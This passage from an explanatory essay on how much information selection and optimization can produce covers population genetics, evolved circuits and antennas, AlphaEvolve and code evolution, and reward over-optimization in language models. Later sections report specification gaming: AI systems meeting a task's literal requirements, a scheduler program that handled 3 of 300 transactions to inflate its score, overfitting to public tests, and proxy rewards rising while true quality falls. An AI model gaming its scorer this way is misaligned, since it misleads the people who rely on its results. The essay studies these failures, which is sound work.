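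Watkins suggests that the large genomes of sexual species may hold information spread thinly over many sites, including some that look like junk. Eigen's limit would still apply to parts that must be exact. A body would also have to read such a diffuse code, and one question in the Computing Community Consortium's slides on this work (2019) is whether that is one function of the elaborate control of gene expression. Watkins didn't know whether such codes would evolve by themselves. The calculation gives the most information that selection could maintain with the most favourable kind of fitness function.

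### The cost of keeping information

Alice discards half her flies in every generation, but natural selection may be much weaker. Hledík and colleagues therefore calculated how much information a population can maintain per unit of selection cost. They started with a single site with a good and a bad version.

If selection is very strong, the site is almost always good and holds 1 bit. Bad mutations arise in Nμ individuals per generation, and excluding one individual from breeding costs log₂(N/(N − 1)), or about 1/(N ln 2). The total cost is μ/ln 2 per generation, so selection maintains

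ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost

This is Eigen's limit again. If selection is weak, with an advantage s much smaller than 1/N, the good version's average share rises from one half to about ½ + Ns/2. That is worth N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. When mutations are also rare, nearly everyone has the same version most of the time, and selection costs nothing while there is nothing to choose between. The average cost is only Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing the first by the second gives N/μ, and a more exact calculation that allows for frequent mutation gives

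N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of cost

In very large populations this approaches 1/(4μ²), which agrees with Watkins.

To test whether information could be spread across many sites, Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each and free recombination. Each good site raised fitness by 1%, and the mutation rate was one in 2,000. Individuals began with about 500 good sites, and this number rose substantially before levelling off. A typical site then held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to being good about two-thirds of the time. Together the sites held 88 bits, and maintaining them took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Under strong selection, maintaining 88 bits would have taken about 50 times as much.

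This result also answers another of Worden's objections. Worden argued that if fitness depends only on the number of good sites, a genome of G sites can encode only log₂ G bits about the phenotype, or about 10 bits for 1,000 sites, because there are only about G possible totals. But relative entropy depends on how improbable a total is, not on how many totals are possible. Similarly, 100 heads in 100 fair tosses is a 100-bit result, although the number of heads can take only 101 values.

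In simulations with 10,000 sites, the population maintained less information than the formula predicts once the cost of selection reached about 0.1, because selection at some sites interfered with selection at others. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every level of cost.

For a population of 10,000 with a mutation rate of 10^−8, the formula for weak selection gives 10^12 bits per unit of cost. The human genome can't store more than 6 × 10^9 bits, so its length is a tighter limit. Hledík and colleagues don't infer how much it actually holds. They expect fewer than 2 bits per letter in the regions where biologists can detect selection, since other sequences would often work as well. Regions with no detectable selection could hold a lot of information in total, even if each letter holds very little.

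### Disagreements about definitions and about biology

Some of the figures in this debate differ because they measure different things. Watkins lets Bob catch only one fly because, if he could catch many, Alice could use a single generation to encode a message in the proportions of different types. Each fly would then carry very little of the message. Hledík and colleagues' bound also covers information held in these proportions, and in populations with a lot of mutation D(X) can be much larger than D(G). A population can therefore gain bits quickly without its members becoming much better designed.

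Other definitions don't involve a comparison with neutral evolution. John Baez's *Information Geometry (Part 16)* (2017) shows that the square of the rate at which a population "learns" information equals the variance of its fitness. Here learning means a change in the shares of different types, regardless of population size.

*Information bounds production in replicator systems* (Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues, 2025) studies information about a changing environment. Its replicators are simple molecules that compete in a flow of raw material. Some grow fastest in strong light and others in weak light. If the mixture retains some trace of yesterday's light, and today's light tends to be similar, the mixture starts the day with better proportions and produces more. The best mixture gives slow growers a head start. This information improves production without any molecule storing a sequence,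 so we can't compare it with Worden's limit or MacKay's.

The remaining disagreements are about biology: how many sites vary at once, how independently their effects combine, how strong selection is at each site, and how often environmental change reverses earlier gains. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and some of the gains were probably lost.

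Worden uses a speed limit on selection to draw conclusions about the human brain. Worden allows a tenth of a bit per generation for brain design over 100 million generations of animals, or 10 million bits in total. At a few bits per generation for the whole body, the past two million years could have added at most a few per cent to that total. People would then share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and language would have to be mostly a new use of older abilities. That may be true, but the limit doesn't imply it if brains vary in many small ways that selection can improve in parallel.

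Worden also rejects the theory, which Noam Chomsky and colleagues support, that a single event within the past 200,000 years gave people the ability to build recursive sentences. If the change needed 24 bits of new design and the breeding population was about 2^13, or 8,000, the chance that anyone in a given generation had it would be 2^−11, or about one in 2,000. But there are some 8,000 generations in 200,000 years, so if every birth were a fresh random draw, the event should have happened about four times. Worden's argument therefore works only if the change needed considerably more than 24 bits.

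## How does human design differ from natural selection?

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, which can design a working program in an afternoon. Natural selection and human design both generate candidates, test them and keep some, so we can compare them stage by stage.

| Stage | Natural selection | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | Mutation and recombination change existing genomes | People change existing designs, guided by ideas about what might work |
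| Testing them | Each organism lives and reproduces, or doesn't | People reject many ideas in thought or by calculation, and build only a few |
| Remembering results | Survivors pass on their genomes | People keep designs, theories and records of failures |
| Looking ahead | A change has to do well enough now | A designer can accept a worse step now for a better result later |
| Borrowing parts | Genes mostly stay within a species | Anyone can copy a part from an unrelated design |

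### How slow is evolution?

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses standard formulas from population genetics to show how slowly a good mutation spreads. If its carriers have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, spreading through a population of N takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

A mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Most such mutations disappear early, because the chance of spreading is only about twice the advantage, or 6%. By the essay's estimate, a particular mutation arises about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. On those figures, a mutation that goes on to spread takes about 1,700 generations to arrive and another 920 to reach everyone.

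Parts that depend on each other take longer to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that carry mutation A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. Once the whole population carries A, B's chance rises to one in ten. Interdependent parts therefore tend to evolve one after another, whereas a programmer can write a hundred of them in an afternoon, each with the others in mind.

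Useful adaptations also rarely pass from one species to another. According to *An Alien God*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, there are as many separate "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. A better snake venom does nothing for foxes, whereas a programmer can post a solution online for everyone. Bacteria are one exception, since they pick up genes from other species. *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* compares such transfers, and sexual reproduction, to the reuse of working modules in technology. However, neither process lets a lineage search for a part it lacks.

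Yudkowsky also reports the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution couldn't in a billion years. This is plausible for some tasks. In the 1990s biologists copied a jellyfish gene for a fluorescent protein into worms, whose cells then glowed. Worms can't breed with jellyfish, so a worm lineage would have had to evolve its own version of this 238-amino-acid protein, perhaps with no benefit from the intermediate steps. But the biologists only copied a gene that had evolved in jellyfish, and nobody at the time could have designed such a protein from scratch.

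### What a search without foresight can't undo

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. On the left side it runs down the neck into the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart, and goes back up. In a giraffe this detour adds several metres. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a fairly direct route to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down, the vessel pulled the nerve with it.

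Each small lengthening of the nerve did little harm. Moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a different path of development in the embryo, with no useful halfway stage. The direct route does work in the fewer than one in a hundred people whose right nerve goes straight to the voice box because the artery it normally loops around is in an unusual place. An engineer could disconnect the nerve and reroute it.

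The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful example. Light has to cross layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-sensitive cells, and the nerve fibres leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. The octopus's eye evolved separately, and its light-sensitive cells face the light, so it has no blind spot. Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a human engineer wouldn't have built the retina backward. But the backward layout places the light-sensitive cells against a layer that nourishes them and recycles their pigment, and other cells guide light through the retina like optical fibres. The blind spot is still a drawback, but it is less clear that an engineer would have chosen the octopus's layout overall.

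Human designs get stuck too, as when a company keeps an awkward file format because too many programs depend on it. But unlike natural selection, people can recognise a better arrangement before adopting it and decide whether it is worth the effort of switching.

### Where blind search has the advantage

In evolution, a huge number of trials can happen at once. A hundred millilitres of bacterial culture can hold 100 billion cells. With about one new mutation per thousand divisions, each doubling produces around 100 million mutations. A genome of 5 million letters has only 15 million possible single-letter changes, so most of these changes will arise each time the culture doubles.

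Selection also doesn't need a model of why something works. Protein engineers often can't predict which changes will improve an enzyme, so they make many random variants, pick the best, and mutate those again. The chemist Frances Arnold shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for this method. Engineers also copy things that evolved, such as the bacterial defence against viruses that the gene-editing tool CRISPR is based on.

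Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued that mutation and selection are a sensible strategy when tests are easy to run and nobody understands the problem well. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms, programs that evolve candidate solutions, are good at adjusting a single shape to satisfy many criteria at once but bad at designing anything large.

### A circuit that nobody would have designed

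*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a search that succeeded without a model. The engineer Adrian Thompson let a genetic algorithm control 100 cells of a rewirable chip through a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock, and a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, so many people thought the task was impossible.

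The algorithm began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip for five seconds, and bred mainly from the better ones. None of the original strings could do the task. The best circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 generations, and the full run of 5,000 generations took about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks. Blind sampling would, on average, find only an 18-bit result in 250,000 tests. Partial credit was essential here too. Earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold.

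Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered to the finished circuit. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

To plan a circuit that uses such effects on paper, a designer would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Thompson explains that people instead divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and build upwards in levels. This wastes some of what the components can do, but the design then doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one chip, which can be large. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same simple oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied by about 6%.

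Thompson's circuit was less fragile than some retellings suggest. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved and made brief errors outside that range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes it as working only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory. On a different part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

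This research largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip and other manufacturers kept their wiring codes secret. Whitley and colleagues have since revived it on a newer chip whose wiring code outsiders had worked out.

Selection rewards whatever passes the test, even if the experimenter intended something else. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes modern AI systems that likewise meet the literal requirements of a task without solving it as intended.

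### An antenna with human help

NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved it with a genetic algorithm and compared it with a contractor's conventional design. Each satellite needed two antennas. A conventional pair achieved 38% efficiency, a mixed pair 80%, and an evolved pair 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. When the mission's orbit changed, the team produced a new design within a month.

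The engineers contributed a great deal. They chose the type of antenna and wrote the scoring rules. At first they required four identical arms. That symmetry leaves a dead zone directly overhead, so they dropped the requirement when the new orbit made coverage there necessary. They also had software that predicted each candidate's performance, so they didn't have to build millions of antennas. The antenna fits Yudkowsky's description of what genetic algorithms do well, since it is a single shape that has to meet several criteria.

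### Design is cumulative too

People rarely invent complicated things from nothing. The amplifier of 1912 combined the vacuum tube with existing parts. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and together they helped make radio possible.

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested how much this kind of reuse can achieve without any insight. Their program started with a single component, the NAND gate. At each step, it wired together up to 12 components at random and compared the results with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If a circuit met a need better than earlier circuits did, it became a component that later circuits could use.

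A circuit could be useful before it was correct. One circuit got the two higher digits of a sum right but the lowest digit wrong. The program later made a correct adder by attaching a few parts to this circuit to fix the error.

Within 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits that added 4-bit numbers and others that checked whether two 4-bit numbers were equal, though not all in the same run. With a shorter list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When Arthur and Polak removed one of those needs, a full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, the program didn't produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The Avida populations likewise never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions.

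An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions of that size. Against a baseline where all of them are equally likely, the adder is a 589,824-bit result. Random wiring, however, produces some functions more often than others. Engineers can build an 8-bit adder from 68 NAND gates, and fewer than 1,000 bits are enough to specify each gate's inputs and which gates supply the outputs, so the adder is worth less than 1,000 bits against a baseline of random 68-gate circuits. Finding it by blind sampling would still be hopeless, but the 589,824-bit figure greatly exaggerates what the program achieved.

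Progress came in bursts. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur writes that a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. The method also depended on a set of needs ordered so that solutions to simple problems were useful for harder ones. It did worse when Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate needs with random functions.

Unlike real inventors, the simulation combined parts at random, and the researchers wrote the list of needs themselves. But as in real technology, any new circuit could include any earlier one. Arthur (2009) argues in *Does Technology Evolve?* that this makes technological evolution quite different from Darwin's kind. New technologies combine existing building blocks, and occasionally people turn a newly discovered phenomenon into a new block.

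Improvements also accumulate in experiments with people. In 2008 the psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked chains of volunteers to make paper aeroplanes or spaghetti towers, with newcomers watching the people before them. Later designs generally did better than earlier ones.

Maxime Derex and colleagues found in 2019 that people can improve a design over successive attempts without understanding why it works. Each volunteer moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then passed their latest results to the next person. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but people's understanding of the physics didn't improve. Letting people pass on their theories as well didn't speed up progress. The theories were usually incomplete, and they narrowed what the next person tried. Some human design is therefore closer to natural selection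 than the table suggests.

### Is thought itself blind?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge, including those from creative thought, come from "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the ones selected.

A search can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a regular pattern is blind because nobody has aimed it at an aircraft they already knew was there. Campbell accepted that people take shortcuts, such as looking across a room instead of bumping into the furniture, or thinking a plan through instead of carrying it out. But he argued that earlier blind searches had produced these shortcuts, and that anyone who goes beyond what they already know has to guess blindly.

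Critics object that human variation is guided. An engineer's ideas are more likely to be useful than random ones, whereas mutations are not generally more likely to occur because they would help the organism. Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* became a test case. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who defends Campbell's theory, found that the sketches didn't move steadily towards the finished work and included many false starts. Robert Weisberg pointed out that the earliest sketches already contained the basic composition. Both observations can be true if Picasso had a general plan and explored the details by trial and error.

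Campbell's argument is hard to refute, partly because anything that guides a guess can count as earlier knowledge, so only the unguided part has to be blind. A more useful question is how much the earlier knowledge helps.

### What a model is worth in bits

A searcher with a model of the problem draws candidates from a different distribution. Suppose a result has probability 2^−k under the baseline distribution and 2^−j under the distribution the model produces. The result still measures k bits, but finding it takes about 2^j trials on average instead of 2^k. The model contributes k − j bits, which Dembski and Marks call active information.

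For example, suppose a machine has 20 switches and works in only one of their 2^20 combinations. Finding that combination is a 20-bit result, and blind sampling needs about a million trials to do it. The table shows what happens if an engineer sets each switch independently, with some chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of setting each switch correctly | Average number of trials | Bits saved by the model |
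|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| 60% | about 27,000 | 5.3 |
| 90% | about 8 | 17 |
| 40% | about 91 million | −6.4 |

Even a weak model helps a lot when it applies to many choices at once. A misleading model is worse than no model at all, which is one reason to prefer blind variation when nobody understands the problem.

A model can also reduce the work each trial takes. NASA's algorithm still tried a great many antenna shapes, but the software modeled them so engineers didn't have to build them.

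Natural selection also changes the distribution. Mutants of a fit parent are usually far more likely to be fit than random genomes, but this advantage comes only from what has worked in that lineage. A person can also build a model from failures, other people's experiments and unrelated problems.

Campbell would add that the model itself came from earlier trials, but people can reuse it. Physicists spent generations working out the laws of electromagnetism, and the antenna team could apply them to each new shape with some computing time. Reusing knowledge like this is a large part of what Yudkowsky means by efficient cross-domain optimization.

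## How strong is machine search, and how is its strength measured?

Natural selection depends on one fact about each organism, the number of offspring it leaves. A machine search can get much more information from a trial, and the amount depends on the method.

### What each trial returns

Gradient descent gets the most information from each trial. A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and the gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the score. Finding the gradient for a network with 8 billion weights by changing one weight at a time and checking the score would take about 8 billion trials. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates all 8 billion effects with about three times the computation needed to run the network once.

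Gradient descent requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. A test that a program either passes or fails has no useful gradient, because most small changes leave the result the same.

Evolutionary algorithms only require information about which candidates did better. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten candidates, so a ranking gives at most 21.8 bits, or about 2.2 bits per trial. An algorithm that only keeps the best five uses at most 8 of those bits, since there are 252 ways to choose five from ten.

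Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. In policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly apply to language models, the model writes several answers to a problem and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. *Iterative RandOpt* points out that one can instead explore by testing slightly altered copies of the model, which is closer to biological mutation.

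### One bit per episode

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argued that policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, gains only about one bit per episode, or complete attempt at a task. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that learns by predicting existing text gets feedback on every token, and each token typically carries about one bit that the model couldn't predict. An episode can run to thousands of tokens, but if it is graded only pass or fail, it returns at most one bit. Reinforcement learning therefore gains roughly a thousandth as much information per token.

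The argument uses the data-processing inequality. Each update to the weights is a direction multiplied by an "advantage", A, which is how far the answer's score was above or below average. The direction is whatever would make that answer more likely, and it depends only on the model and the answer, not on the reward. So everything the update G reveals about the unknown reward function R comes through the advantage:

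I(G;R | training so far) ≤ H(A)

If the advantage can take B different values, this is at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

A very small set of weights should therefore be able to hold everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's own weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the smallest add-on has about 3 million. Thinking Machines trained it on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The add-on learned as well as the full model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, learned at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

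The experiment fits the argument but doesn't measure the bits. A small add-on would also be enough if the model needed only a small change for some other reason.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the result carries 0.08 bits on average, and a model that never passes learns nothing from it.

*sft v rl* (2025) collects several replies. Rishabh Agarwal objected that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. The single success does carry 20 bits, but the average over all attempts, including failures, is about 0.00002 bits per episode. Susan Zhang pointed out that the limit comes from giving one pass-or-fail reward at the end, and that rewarding intermediate steps could provide more information. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients, since a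 method that also learned to predict its environment could gain much more from each episode.

This argument doesn't explain why reinforcement learning on language models works quickly, sometimes with strong gains after ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that it works because the reward's few bits are all about success, whereas most of the many bits from predicting text concern wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds. The essay's evidence is that training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, although it uses far more bits.

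On this account, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes and needs only a small change. It would be hopeless for learning a language from scratch. The essay's author calls the explanation speculative, but it fits the earlier example of the locked display, where a few bits of information allowed many bits of optimization. Suppose a model checks its work on one answer in 1,000, and only checked answers are right. Learning that checking helps might take a few bits. A model that always checks then achieves a 10-bit result on every problem, measured against its earlier behaviour.

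### A language model that writes the mutations

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model, like an engineer, can propose changes that are much more likely to work, and a separate program can score the results. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. Each cycle then has five steps:

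1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of some existing lines and their replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates cheaply.
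5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, where the program can become a parent.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to a source of mutations and the scoring function to fitness. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It needed thousands of outputs from its language models, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, needed millions.

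### From 48 multiplications to an exponent of 9/4

The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer than 49 and could also be applied to blocks of larger matrices.

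AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers. It did this indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for ways of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces. Each such sum corresponds to a multiplication method, with one piece per multiplication.

A candidate program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts, so a program could improve its score before it broke any record. The successful line of descent included 15 mutations. Among other changes, they added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty for values far from integers or half-integers, which made the answer easier to round to an exact one. Gradient descent did the inner search, and selection among a language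 model's proposals improved the program that ran that search.

Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon showed that fractions are enough, without complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refined the method but still used 48 multiplications.

Applied to ever larger blocks, a 48-multiplication method multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. For very large matrices, theorists had brought the record exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024, and many of them expected the true exponent to be 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

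OpenAI had shown in October that exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 are achievable. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then proved this independently by constructing the methods explicitly, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gave an explicit algorithm. The November proof shows that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

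AlphaEvolve's scoring program can confirm that 48 multiplications are enough for 4-by-4 matrices, but it can't show that 47 are too few. The November result doesn't show this either, because its lower bound for n-by-n matrices is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is only 12 for 4-by-4 matrices. For large matrices, however, the bound lets us say how far any method could be from the best possible, which we couldn't learn from the method's improbability under a random baseline.

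### Does the model or the selection do the work?

Novikov and colleagues tested what selection contributes to AlphaEvolve by giving its language model the same initial program every time, so that no proposal built on an earlier one. Results were clearly worse for matrix multiplication and for a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results for matrix multiplication were also worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model.

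Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best, which is best-of-n selection. Sequential sampling also includes some earlier programs in the prompt, chosen at random from those that ran, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each simple method also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

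The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, so luck could explain some results. Changing the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. On one problem where a lower score is better, all three methods reached 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated it so that the search covered more possibilities, all three reached 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve also did better with expert advice in the prompt, reaching its published result for packing circles in all three runs, compared with one of three without the advice.

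Comparisons also depend on what we count. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), one evolutionary proposal uses about as many tokens as six independent samples, partly because its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of strategy and task. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own settings or code, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

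*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found evidence on the other side when it evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. But the experiment counted proposals instead of tokens, which may have favoured evolution.

Selection adds so little here, although the weasel program depended on it, because the baseline is different. A language model has learned from programs that people spent decades improving, so its first attempts often work. A result worth hundreds of bits against random text might be worth only ten against the model's own output, and finding it would take about a thousand draws.

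Search histories also show less accumulation than one might expect. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. About 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In 13 of 15 cases, tuning the numerical settings of a program from the middle of a run did at least as well as the rest of the run.

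Simple forms of selection can be very cheap. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records for $28 with a single script that keeps one champion program and no database. It can be hard to tell which search produced a result. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) notes that some of ShinkaEvolve's published contest results started from programs written by another system, which generates about a thousand programs per problem.

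Better feedback may help more than a better way of choosing parent programs. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), the language model is given feedback on which parts of a program affected which measurements. On ten datasets, this search needed a median of 31 iterations to reach the score that an earlier method reached in 100.

Partial credit matters for the same reason. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) searched for faster ways to fit equations to data. They scored incorrect programs by how far the programs fell short, because giving them all the same failing score would have eliminated ideas that nearly worked. Using about $10 and 200 programs per search, they found methods up to twice as fast as existing optimized methods on a large particle-physics dataset. Depending on the task, a search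 repays its cost after roughly 500 to 70,000 uses of the new method.

### Distance from a starting model

When a search starts from a trained model, that model is a natural baseline. Researchers often measure the amount of optimization by the relative entropy of the new model's outputs with respect to the original model's. They estimate it by sampling answers from the new model and averaging the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the new model gives each of its answers a probability of about 2^−20 and the original model gives them about 2^−35, the relative entropy is about 15 bits.

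This also limits how much a given number of bits can raise scores. If the old model's scores follow a bell curve, raising their average by m standard deviations takes at least m²/2 nats (about 0.72m² bits), a standard result that appears in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026). That is at least 0.7 bits for one standard deviation, 2.9 for two and 6.5 for three. Best-of-n selection comes close to this limit. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and takes 8.5 bits, and no method could raise the average by more than 3.44 standard deviations with that many bits.

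But relative entropy does not depend on the ordering. A model that switches from English to French moves far from its starting point whether or not its answers improve. Garrabrant's measure avoids this problem by counting only the smallest change that would have done as well, but it is much harder to calculate for a language model.

### When the proxy rises and the true score falls

A search usually selects on a proxy, and strong enough selection can favour the proxy's errors. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect with language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

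The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the relative entropy in nats, these curves fitted the gold score's change from its starting level:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is 9 bits or about 1,400 draws. It falls back to its starting value at 36 bits.

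Larger proxy models gave higher peaks in the gold score. Reinforcement learning used much more relative entropy than best-of-n for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues warned against using relative entropy to compare the two. Because the gold score came from a model, the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be with human judges. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

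The same thing happens in program search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes a transaction-scheduling task in which the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests that the search hadn't used. Two of the four systems they compared had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

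### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing relative entropy from the starting model. In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that this can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the proxy overrates an output by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. If a model learns to produce them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average proxy score rises by at least 10, and this takes only 0.12 bits. If it learns to produce errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average also rises by at least 10, but this takes only 0.0002 bits. If the errors followed a bell curve, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would take at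 least 72 bits.

The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the model barely changes and its work gets no better. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The open-source reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell, which suggests that errors in practice often depend on what the output is like.

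Also in 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one remedy, which is to use the chi-squared divergence as the penalty. It averages the factor by which each output has become more likely, rather than the logarithm of that factor. In the example it comes to about 100 for both strategies, so seeking rarer and larger errors no longer reduces the measured change. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues used the same divergence to design an alternative to best-of-n selection that doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

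### Quantilizers

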